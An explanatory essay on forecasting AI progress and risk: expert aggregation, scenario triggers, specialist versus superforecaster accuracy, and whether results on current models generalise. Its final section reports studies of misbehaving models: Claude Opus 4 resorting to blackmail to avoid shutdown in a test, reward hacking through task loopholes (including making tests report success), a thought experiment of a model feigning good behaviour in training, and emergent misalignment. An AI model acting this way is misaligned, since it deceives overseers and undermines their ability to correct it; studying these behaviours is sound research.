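Lohn shows how to combine expert forecasts using two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident in catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent. If they represent ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 per cent, and its Plausibility is 100 per cent because neither expert has evidence against it.

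If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly conflict:

both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2 per cent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead.

| Meaning of the remaining confidence | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
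|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

The same two figures therefore produce a Belief of 3, 4.2 or 32 per cent, depending on what the analyst assumes. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. The brief's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. The answers would at least show whether a low estimate comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence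 of danger.

### Scenarios and triggers

Planners can also work without a probability. Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do when they plan for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and lack adequate preparation. For AI, these would include the arrival of human-level systems within a few years.

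Sarma and colleagues then separate policies that are useful in every scenario from those that depend on a date. Training government staff to evaluate AI systems is worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict emergency safety rules make sense mainly if it comes soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it doesn't. Different policies should also respond to different evidence:

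| Policy | Evidence that should guide it |
|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | Demonstrated capabilities, ideally before release |
| Support for research and training | None in particular; it should continue whatever the forecasts |
| Help for displaced workers | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity |

Help for workers still needs advance preparation, because governments take years to set up retraining programmes and improve unemployment insurance.

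A trigger is an observation that people agree beforehand will make them revisit a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners revise their assumptions about longer timelines: AI systems completing, on their own, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Triggers partly answer the evidence dilemma, because people can agree on what would count as a warning before they know whether it will come.

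But Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically. It is hard to judge how much a threshold matters before a system crosses it, so a trigger should start a reassessment rather than a fixed response. This is sensible, but a reassessment also lets people explain away an unwelcome result. Governments could limit this by naming in advance who will reassess the plan and how soon, and by defining terms such as "half of AI research".

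Scenario planning also involves judgements of likelihood. A planner who prepares for rapid AI progress but not for an alien landing has decided that only the first is plausible, without having to say whether its chance is 5 or 50 per cent. Some plans depend on that difference, because money spent on one scenario is not available for another. Sarma and colleagues point out that the threat of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of precaution, while the innovations that regulation prevents are impossible to count.

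### When an action is worth its cost

Cost helps to show when the difference between two estimates matters. Suppose an action costs C and would avert a loss L that otherwise has a probability p. The action pays on average if

p × L > C, or p > C / L

To use this rule, a government doesn't need to know p exactly. It only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. With estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent, the results are:

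| Cost of the action, as a share of the loss | Worth it at 0.12%? | Worth it at 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | No | Yes |
| 30% | No | No |

If the loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the cheapest action would cost $100 billion. The sceptics and the concerned group could both support that action without settling their dispute, but they would have to settle it to agree on the $5 trillion action. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates more precise. However, they also want those policies to be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, which is a stricter test.

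The calculation assumes that the action would certainly remove all of the risk. If it would remove only half, p has to be halved, and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent becomes 0.06 per cent, too low to justify even the cheapest action. The calculation also assumes that the action has no other benefits or harms. A restriction on AI might delay useful medicines, or increase the risk it was meant to reduce, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing everything as equivalent to a certain loss of 1 per cent, though few people would treat them as equivalent for their own savings. It also leaves out who pays, whether a cheaper action would do as well, and whether it would be better to wait and learn more.

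The rule also becomes hard to use when L is enormous. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, because it prevents all future lives, then C / L is close to zero and nearly any precaution passes. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after the idea that a mugger could get your wallet by threatening a terrible enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Many are, but Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody has justified them. A more cautious approach is to use a limited loss, such as the deaths of people now alive, and check whether the precaution still passes.

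### What words leave out

People who refuse to give a probability usually still describe the risk in words. Suppose a researcher says there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Nobody can score this statement, because one listener might take "high" to mean 10 per cent and another 60. If no takeover happens, critics can call the researcher wrong and supporters can say that a high risk isn't a certainty. If the researcher had given a probability and defined a takeover, other people could score the forecast and add it to a longer record.

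Cosmos Institute objects that no outcome could prove a 30 per cent estimate wrong. The same is true of a single forecast of rain, but weather forecasters make many similar forecasts that other people can check together. Forecasts of AI takeover can't be checked this way because there will never be a large set of takeovers to check them against.

Even without such a set, numbers are useful for showing how opinion changes, as a product manager at Metaculus argued in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The site's combined forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it would not.

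An example in the same reply accidentally shows another advantage of stating probabilities. A sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which the sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance. These numbers are inconsistent. The chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe is already 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

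Explicit numbers may also help people agree on what to do. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a decades-long dispute in California between oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen over what to do with old offshore oil platforms. A model that set out their assumptions and options led 20 of 22 organisations to support the same plan. The model gave them specific assumptions to argue about, though their agreement doesn't show that it was accurate. This was also a much easier case than AI catastrophe, because the parties could measure many of the costs involved.

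A probability doesn't determine how alarmed people should be. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But anyone who had heard only the word "optimist" would probably have assumed a far lower risk. They would not have guessed that, by the cost rule, her estimate could justify spending up to 15 per cent of the loss to prevent it.

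## Whether specialists forecast AI better than non-specialists

Most forecasts of unbuilt systems depend at some point on someone's judgement, so it matters whose. People who work on AI know the technology best, but superforecasters have proven records on other subjects, and outsiders have sometimes noticed problems that specialists overlooked. For several years, the best-known answer to whether specialists forecast AI better came from a misread spreadsheet, which seemed to show that specialists and non-specialists made much the same predictions about when AI would arrive.

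### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. They classed 62 of the dated predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found little difference between the two groups. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34 per cent of the expert predictions and 39 per cent of the non-expert ones. The pattern was much the same in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on AI timelines, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014.

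Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, explained the mistake in 2016 on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The published data had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority", but no column that separated experts from non-experts. The "expert authority" column seems to have covered both specialists who gave a date without reasons and non-specialists who relied on specialists' opinions. It contained 62 predictions, which left 33 others, the same numbers as in the 2012 paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

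Both groups in the comparison mixed specialists with non-specialists, because a specialist who explained a prediction counted as a non-expert and a journalist who quoted specialists could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, was in the non-expert group, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom was in the expert group. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others were in both, because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them.

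Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation. The table gives the share of each group's predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away and the share that put it more than 75 years away.

| Group | 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

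The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The researchers working towards AGI may have expected it sooner because they knew more, or they may have chosen that work because they already expected it to succeed soon. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or how accurate the predictions were. Grace's correction therefore removed a reason to think that specialists have no advantage, but it isn't evidence that they have one.

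### Shanteau's conditions

The psychologist Shanteau found that experts' performance depends largely on the task, and in 1992 he listed ten conditions for good judgement. Predictions of human-level AI meet few of them, but some short-range forecasts about AI meet more.

| Experts do better when | Next year's best score on a known test | The date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| the subject stays the same | Mostly | No |
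| they judge things, not behaviour | Unclear | Unclear |
| they agree on what they are looking at | Mostly | No |
| the problem is fairly predictable | Often | Doubtful |
| people expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| the task repeats | Yes | No |
| they get feedback | Within a year | After decades, if at all |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | Yes | Only in part |
| they can break the problem into parts | Yes | Only in part |
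| they have tools to help them decide | Yes, such as trend lines | Few |

A specialist might therefore be worth trusting about next year's test scores but no better than anyone else at forecasting 2060. Specialists can also practise on related questions with quick answers, such as how a laboratory's finished but unpublished experiment turned out. In many fields where specialists judge poorly, they still know which factors matter, but a simple formula built from their own criteria does better because it applies them more consistently.

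Armstrong and Sotala saw disagreement among specialists as another reason to distrust them. If two people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, they argued, those conclusions can't have come from the training. This goes too far, since two doctors may disagree about a diagnosis and both still be right more often than their patients. But when large numbers of specialists hold each view, an outsider has to choose between them, and there is no evidence that people are good at this. Armstrong and Sotala suggested looking for a good track record, clear predictions that could fail, and less attachment to a single theory.

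### Dreyfus in 1965

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI when he wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. As Armstrong and colleagues recount, he ridiculed the field's claims and described a pattern in its history in which researchers had an early success, made grand claims, ran into unexpected difficulties, and disappointed everyone. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also fade, and that good chess programs were still a long way off.

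Dreyfus also explained why. Human language is full of ambiguities that people resolve from context, and people recognise objects through processes they are not aware of, so programmers would find it hard to write rules for either. This was a good account of the trouble AI researchers later had.

Dreyfus then drew a conclusion that his reasons did not support. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about machines that were not digital. But digital computers later beat every human at chess, and language models running on digital chips now routinely handle ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus was right about how hard it would be to write the rules by hand, but he did not foresee that researchers would find methods that don't require this, such as training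 neural networks on examples.

Hubert Dreyfus was closer to the truth than the specialists who organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. It was still reasonable to doubt him in 1965, because he was contradicting the people who built the programs and philosophy had contributed little to AI apart from logic. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists of the time should have allowed that he might be partly right, and watched whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment continued. They don't conclude that outsiders should generally be believed, because most outside predictions are wrong. Nobody has a list of the other outsiders who criticised AI in the 1960s, so his case can't show how often such critics are right.

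### Judging an argument without its author

Armstrong and colleagues would give specialists some leeway when an argument has a gap, because years of work may have taught them things they can't fully put into words. They would judge a non-specialist's argument only on its stated premises and steps, regardless of the author's reputation.

Judging a non-specialist's prediction by its argument alone is hard because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone impressive in one way is impressive in others. For example, a celebrated physicist's opinion of AI sounds more authoritative than it is. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reading a non-specialist's prediction without knowing who made it. If that is impossible, readers can imagine that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, an American terrorist who opposed modern technology.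 If their opinion of the argument changes with the name, they are still judging the author.

Applied to Dreyfus, the method would have kept much of what he got right and dropped his worst mistake. A reader in 1965 who didn't know his name could have checked his point about ambiguity by giving a program the sentence "She saw the man with the telescope" and asking who had the telescope. The same reader could have set aside his claim that computers were near their limit, because it rested on little except his own judgement.

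Blind reading, though, hides an author's record on similar questions and any financial interest in the answer, both of which are evidence. It also doesn't work for a bare probability, which comes with no argument to assess. How much leeway specialists get should depend on the question. An engineer who has trained dozens of models deserves some when predicting that a training run will fail, but is a non-specialist on how governments would respond to human-level AI.

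### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct comparison of specialists and superforecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The institute counts 80 of the 169 participants as superforecasters and 89 as experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general.

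Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of non-specialists, joined mixed teams, and looked at other teams' forecasts. They gave their reasons at every stage and could win money for persuasive ones.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

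However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

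The comparison supports using a careful forecaster, specialist or not, over a casual one, and a group over an individual. It gives less support to using specialists or non-specialists where a good trend line exists.

### Where the specialists were closer

The two groups tied overall but differed on AI. The table shows four results that surprised both groups, with the probability each group had given them. MATH consists of mathematics problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

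| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Superforecasters' Brier score | Specialists' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The Olympiad scores are (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Both groups scored worse on all four questions than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 per cent.

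The Brier score makes the two Olympiad forecasts look similar, but the specialists had considered the result 3.7 times as likely. One could multiply such ratios across the table and conclude that the evidence favours the specialists by a factor of about 65:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be a mistake, because the four results aren't independent and all reflect the same improvement in language models. If they count as one surprise, the factor is between 2 and 4, a modest advantage.

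Specialists also forecast AI training costs better than superforecasters did. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $65 million, while the superforecasters' was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* noted in 2023 that a leaked figure already put GPT-4's training cost at $63 million. Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low.

The specialists may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because specialists tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study and AI did progress quickly. Results on climate technology suggest the second explanation, since both groups expected too much progress there and the specialists were further off. The specialists predicted that by 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount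 of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air each year, the specialists' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, against an actual 0.01 million. A handful of questions can't settle this, especially since different specialists answered the AI and climate questions.

It is also uncertain how much the AI specialists knew about building AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the specialists he dealt with. If his experience was typical, the tournament mostly compared superforecasters with people who study the risks of AI, and it provides little evidence about how well engineers who train large models forecast.

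### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help to show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The two groups' final medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were far apart, at 3 per cent for AI specialists and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters. They agreed on natural causes such as asteroid impacts, which both gave about a 0.004 per cent chance of ending humanity by 2100. The past provides a usable rate for these natural causes but not for extinction caused by AI.

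Short-run accuracy did not help show whether higher or lower estimates of long-run risk were more credible. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

A weak relationship could still exist. If there were no relationship at all, a sample of 169 people would usually produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15 by chance. And a score based on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill, which shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

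observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

If the reliability were 0.25, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which would be hard to tell from chance.

Another problem is that people who disagreed about the risk mostly agreed about the near future. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most and least worried thirds of participants gave similar short-run forecasts. If both groups expect the same things by 2024, events up to then can't show which is right about 2100. Early data also look much the same whether a trend will stay flat or grow exponentially.

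Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. The paper suggests that people more freely look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. Another possible explanation, and a more charitable one, is that someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

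The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts did give lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is a poor reason to prefer the lower numbers. People often overestimate how much others agree with them, and strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other participants were. Anyone who has an unusual opinion and makes this mistake will predict the group's forecasts badly, whether or not the opinion is correct.

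For now, accuracy on short-run questions gives little reason to trust one group over the other about long-run risk. Karger advises working through a decision with each group's numbers and treating the decision as uncertain if it changes. He also warns against averaging the two forecasts on the assumption that the truth lies in between, since both could be too high or both too low.

### What each group expects now

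Superforecasters, specialists and members of the public answer the same questions in LEAP, the institute's continuing panel. The table gives median forecasts from several LEAP surveys, including one about ForecastBench that Good Judgment quotes.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
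| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Capacity of very large data centres at the end of 2030 | 86 GW | 92 GW | 83 GW |
| Year three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2033 | 2032 | 2031 |

No group expects the fastest progress on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and superforecasters mostly give similar answers, and that when they differ, specialists usually expect more progress. But superforecasters gave an earlier date than specialists for AI to do eight-hour tasks. They also gave the earliest date for AI to beat them at forecasting, where they are arguably the specialists. If specialised AI systems did catch up with the best human forecasters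 on that test in 2026, as Astral Codex Ten reported, all three groups' dates were too late, and the superforecasters' date was the closest.

The forecasts of time horizons looked too low almost immediately. Before the spring 2026 survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two medians. Even at METR's slowest estimate of the trend, a doubling every seven months, the record would pass both within about six weeks. The eight-hour forecasts cannot be checked yet, but the public's date of 2037 would now require progress to slow drastically.

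Specialists were similarly surprised in late 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard programming problems was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, five years ahead of the forecast. The advance looks smaller when counted in problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, and the four best models at the time of the question had already solved three between them.

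Superforecasters have been changing their minds faster than specialists. In two LEAP surveys about nine months apart, respondents forecast how AI would rank by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technologies, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the specialists' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' larger shift could mean that they respond better to evidence, or that their first estimates needed more correction.

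### Incentives and self-selection

Forecasters may have reasons to give an answer they don't believe. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so a forecaster who cares only about winning might as well ignore the possibility. The 2022 tournament tried to avoid this by rewarding other things, such as persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts of smaller events that might come first.

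Reputation would not be much of an incentive either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 at 3 per cent, and another puts it at 0.38 per cent. They give humanity a 97 per cent and a 99.62 per cent chance of avoiding that fate. If humanity does avoid it, the outcome would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.03, too little to noticeably change either forecaster's reputation.

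The Maes-Garreau law is the theory that AI researchers predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions by comparing each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates fell within five years of that life expectancy, so the theory had little support.

Another theory is that researchers choose dates about twenty years away because these make their work sound important without any risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong's regrouped data fit this fairly well, since researchers working towards AGI chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead most often and people outside the field chose them least often. But the data would fit equally well if people who expect AI within that time were more likely to work on it.

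Self-selection can produce a consensus without anyone learning anything. Imagine a field in which half the researchers expect AGI soon and half don't. If AI companies hire 30 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second, three quarters of the researchers they hire will expect AGI soon. An outsider who polls them might mistake this majority for a sign of inside knowledge.

The tournament had selection problems that could bias its results in different directions. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, while some of the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and that 42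 per cent of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

Staff of AI laboratories are the hardest group to assess. They can often use models months before the public can, which should make them better at forecasting the near future. But many probably joined because they expected rapid progress, and they may own shares whose value depends on other people expecting it too. Confidentiality may also prevent them from explaining what they know. People who study AI risk, by contrast, are tempted to exaggerate danger, since their field matters more if the danger is large.

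Forecasting scores could help to distinguish knowledge of the field from other advantages, such as early access to models. If laboratory staff beat outsiders on questions that resolve within six months but not on questions that take three years, their advantage probably comes from early access, and their forecasts of when AGI will arrive deserve no special weight. If they also beat outsiders on the three-year questions, they probably understand something about the direction of the field that outsiders don't. LEAP could provide data for this comparison, although its panel includes relatively few employees of the leading laboratories.

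## Whether findings from existing systems carry over to later ones

Specialists and superforecasters can study only the AI systems that exist now. An experiment on a current system is evidence about a later one only if the later system resembles it in whatever produced the result, and researchers often don't know what that was.

### Three guides to later systems

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of blog posts, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that AI systems change qualitatively as they grow. One post, *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, compares them to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that the physicist Enrico Fermi built in Chicago. With 57 layers, the pile would have consumed itself within two hours if left alone and killed everyone nearby, while with 56 it would have done nothing. Fermi knew from theory and careful measurement where the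 threshold was, but AI developers have no comparable theory or way to measure it.

A forecaster who only extrapolates from current systems will therefore miss things. *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* recommends using three guides, which tend to go wrong in different ways.

Existing systems don't show abilities that appear only in later ones, though they are the obvious place to start. The language models of 2018 could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. GPT-3 often could in 2020, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to.

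Humans would have been a better guide in that case, since people routinely learn from a few examples. Steinhardt suggests looking at what people do well and machines do badly, and expecting later systems to catch up. It is risky to assume that those systems will resemble us in other ways too. A commenter on the post recalled someone arguing that AI isn't dangerous because a machine that thought hard enough would realise that hurting people is wrong. That inference fails even for humans, since some sociopaths understand morality very well but aren't motivated by it.

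The third guide is the thought experiment, usually one about a perfect optimiser, such as Bostrom's AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories. It can help people notice dangers they would miss with the other two guides. But it leaves out most of what researchers know about neural networks, and Steinhardt thinks people who rely on it tend to be too pessimistic.

*Anchor Weights for ML* assigns rough weights to different guides for forecasting future AI systems: 4 to existing systems, 3 to complex systems such as brains and ecosystems, 2 to thought experiments and 0.3 to humans. These weights are personal judgements and would change with the question.

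Steinhardt also argued that well-chosen experiments generalise further than theorists expect. In 2013 researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. By 2022 networks had changed a great deal, but as far as he knew they all still had this weakness, and the best partial remedy was still to train them on altered images. In biology, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria in the mid-twentieth century, and much of what they and their successors learned about genes also held for humans.

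One reader objected that those biologists already knew a lot about humans, whereas aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent creatures on Earth reproduce by splitting. Steinhardt grants that findings generalise because of some mechanism, and that people often recognise the mechanism only in hindsight. If so, his examples show that some findings last, but a forecaster still can't easily tell which of today's findings will.

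### What the inference assumes

Anyone who infers a later model's behaviour from that of a current one assumes that developers will train it in a similar way, that the training will reward similar behaviour, and that the later model will have no new abilities that change how it behaves.

The first assumption failed for Anthropic's safety training. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was going to shut it down and was having an affair. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?* that the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of the relevant scenarios. Most of its safety training had consisted of conversations, and Anthropic concluded that this had worked for chatbots but was not enough for agents. The company then changed the training and says that newer models no longer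 behave this way, so the 96 per cent figure soon became a poor guide to later agents.

Incentives can change even when the training method doesn't. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month to review them. More than 10 per cent had problems such as broken instructions, wrong settings or loopholes, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). A model earns its reward on a sound task by doing the work, but the same network may earn more by cheating if the task has a loophole.

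Steinhardt's main thought experiment, which resembles Carlsmith's account of scheming, shows how the ability to plan ahead could matter. Suppose a model has a goal that differs from what its developers reward, and it goes through 10 rounds of training before acting 1,000 times after release. It gains one point, by its own measure, each time it pursues its goal, but if it does so during training, the training program removes the goal. A model that considers only the current round will pursue its goal immediately and lose it, while one that plans ahead can behave well for 10 rounds and then collect 1,000 points. Although both receive the same training and the same rewards, tests of the short-sighted model would not reveal what the planner will do after release.

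Steinhardt doubts that events would follow this story exactly, but his doubts about how likely it is don't justify assuming that good behaviour in training will continue afterwards.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with code that had security flaws, which the assistant didn't mention. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure, suggested theft as a way to make money, or advised a bored user to try expired medicines. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had led to bad behaviour in general.

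Models trained on the same amount of secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the insecure code when the user in each example gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote them.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list that mixed the real results with other possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the team was surprised too. Some people who worry about AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, speculated that the results were good news, since a small amount of good training might make a model good in general. Steinhardt had expected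 networks to extend their training in a few natural ways, and this may be one of them, but his expectation had not led anyone to look for it.

The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, a 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the original team had selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

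Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and had it complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another AI system rated the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the ratings were after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, for every model with a statistically significant change in at least one pair of runs.

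| Model | Parameters | First pair of runs | Second pair of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the twelve models changed significantly both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. The effect may be more common than that count suggests, since Llama-3.1-70B changed more on average than Qwen3-235B but was left out of the count because of one pair of runs. Still, someone who studied only small models because they are cheaper could easily have concluded that the effect didn't exist.

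Newer models may be less prone to emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause it. The two newest models were the least susceptible, although there was no consistent trend with age. If size strengthens the effect and newer training methods weaken it, the existing results don't show how susceptible the next large model will be.

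Developers may also be able to prevent the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, stopping the training early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Retraining models on good examples was a less reliable remedy. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after only a few such examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

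### Models that learn to cheat

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples for their model to imitate. A model can also pick up bad behaviour through reinforcement learning, by finding a way to earn rewards without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) compares it to a student who learns that a teacher marks essays by word count and fills the page with "blah".

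In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else changes when a model learns to cheat. The researchers first told a model about some tricks, either in a prompt or through invented documents added to its training text. One trick was to end a program with a command that made the testing software report success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

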